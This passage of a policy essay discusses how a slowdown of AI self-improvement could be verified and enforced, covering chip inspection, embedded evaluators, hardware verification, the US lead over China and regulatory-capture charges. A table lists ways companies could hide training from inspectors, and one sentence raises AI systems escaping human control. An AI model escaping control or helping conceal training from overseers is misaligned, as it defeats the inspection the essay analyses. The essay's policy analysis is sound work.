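Chips are harder to police because nobody proposes to ban them. The same chips can run a model for customers and train a new one later that day, and the building looks much the same from outside. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were being used for as well as how many there were. Anthropic thinks that even detecting a violation, a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies.

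A brake aimed at self-improvement needs still more detail than a limit on training, because it matters which model did the work.

| What inspectors would observe | What it would tell them | How a company could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Whether a successor is on the way | Present the run as work for customers, or split it between sites |
| Compute for experiments | How much research is going on | Label capability experiments as safety research |
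| Internal use of models | Whether a new model is helping to build the next | Use a model that the rules don't cover, or have another company do the work |

Amodei's main answer is to put evaluators inside the companies, as regulators sometimes do with banks. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the schedule of training jobs, talk to researchers, and notice a new model's name in the logs of a capability experiment during its first 14 days. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

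Evaluators currently have only the access that companies choose to give them. Anthropic, for example, dropped METR's planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anyone enforcing a limit like the one in SB 27 would need that information, and a law could give evaluators a right to it.

Evaluators inside American companies would not reassure China, and neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its companies' training code. Brakel therefore wants countries to invest in *hardware verification*, technology in or around chips that could show what the chips are doing. Each chip might, for example, keep a tamper-resistant record of its work, and inspectors could compare a sample of these records with what the company had declared. If a company used 5% of its chips for undeclared training, checking 60 chips at random would give inspectors about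 a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used that way.

Sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about, so countries would also have to track where advanced chips go, which is more like counting missiles. Brakel says hardware verification could make a future deal possible, so a slowdown that has to work in 2027 will probably depend on people and paperwork rather than on hardware.

### Whether slowing down hands the lead to others

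Anthropic conceded in June that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Parekh relays Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months.

A law binding every American frontier developer deals with the domestic half of this objection. If they all wait 60 days after each new model, their ranking should stay roughly the same, but Chinese developers would not have to wait. If Gould and Bostock's estimate is right, a 60-day rule would set the American companies back 126 days, between a third and just over two thirds of a lead of six to twelve months. The real loss might be smaller, since followers learn from the leader's products and might slow down too.

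Amodei wants to protect the American lead with tighter controls on exports to China. Lifland concludes instead that a slowdown would probably require a deal with China, because the many years that the AI Futures Project considers necessary would far outlast that lead. If so, a slowdown only in the United States can allow time for negotiations but can't replace them.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

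In September, White House adviser David Sacks presented the panic over AI as a political ploy by major companies, and suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which helped set off the panic, had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). AIAIAI.FYI reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan *regulatory capture*, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller rivals.

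The outline would spare small companies because it applies only at or near the frontier, and Anthropic would be among the first companies it slowed. But slowing every company near the frontier also protects those already ahead, because a newcomer would face the full set of obligations just as it became a serious competitor.

Warnings can also be good for business, because a company that calls its product dangerously capable is also advertising its capability. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors won't always punish a company for holding back.

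None of this shows that the warnings are false. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and it found that progress had roughly doubled. More than a thousand employees of competing companies signed the July statement, and many of them would gain nothing from rules that favoured Anthropic. Brakel, who says AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves, wants stricter rules than Amodei does.

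The suspicion of self-interest works better as an argument about who should write and enforce the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself when Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. On this view, the worst choice of adjudicator is the one in the last row of the table of proposals. Brakel also warns governments against giving companies a liability shield, which would protect them from lawsuits. Including such a shield in a pacing law would be a much clearer sign of regulatory capture than the waiting period is.

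### Companies that call for a brake and keep accelerating

The day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had released new frontier models three weeks earlier.

The companies argue in their defence that none of them can safely stop alone. The July statement describes "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down unilaterally. This is a real collective-action problem, and it isn't hypocritical to want a rule for everyone while competing under the present rules. But the signatories include people who run research at several of the leading companies. They could design a joint waiting period, or at least publish how they use new models internally, without waiting for the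 US government. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said when he signed that laboratories should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily.

Anthropic has already taken measures, though they differ a good deal in how much they affect self-improvement. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. The pause protects the public but doesn't slow self-improvement, because staff can still use the models internally, and it might even free compute for research. Delaying the next training run and moving researchers to safety work do slow self-improvement. Constantin reports that more than 100 staff, including several of the most senior capabilities leads, are making this move, on top of the dozens who moved earlier.

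Amodei admits to a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since leading the field gives the company more power to pull rivals toward better practices but also speeds the field up. Outsiders can judge the result by whether Anthropic keeps its promise to extend the delay in January if its safety work falls short, and whether it raises the 14 days toward the 60 it recommends for everyone else.

### Delayed benefits and delayed safety research

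If AI would otherwise produce a cure for a disease in 2029, a four-month delay would mean the deaths of people whom the cure would have saved. Amodei, the main advocate of a waiting period, knows the harm of a late cure personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Slowing self-improvement need not take existing AI away from anyone, though. Under SB 27, a company could sell a new model to hospitals and drug developers on the day it finished training, while its own researchers waited to use it to build the next one. That wait would delay later models, but if Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects, getting those models a few months later may harm the public less than it seems. Delayed benefits also usually still arrive, whereas people might never regain control of AI systems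 that had escaped it.

Safety research could suffer if researchers had to use weaker models, which is why Anthropic's waiting period and SB 27 both exempt it. The exemption reduces this harm but makes a slowdown harder to enforce. An experiment on why a model makes mistakes, for example, can serve alignment and also show how to train a better model. Inspectors would have to judge the purpose of research as well as its size, or accept that some capability research will continue as nominal safety research.

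### Whether to stop now

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's September essay, Häggström thought the offer meant slowing to about 50 km/h, but revised that estimate to 85 km/h because of the 14-day wait. Häggström thinks the only sensible thing to do is stop the car.

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that building it safely is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. The case for slowing down rather than stopping depends on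 that claim. A series of waits plus outside testing might nearly be enough if researchers need only another year or two, but it clearly isn't if they need ten.

Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI R&D as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume R&D as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

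A full stop would be simpler to verify than a waiting period in one respect, because inspectors would only have to establish that no large training run was under way, not which model had helped with which experiment. But the incentive to cheat would be greater, because a company that trained in secret for a year while everyone else stood still could gain an enormous lead. A pause before any deal would also give up part of the American lead, with no guarantee that China would respond. Lifland's plan therefore depends on China choosing to negotiate rather than using the time to catch up, and the hotline and the promise of unspecified guardrails are too little evidence to tell whether it would.
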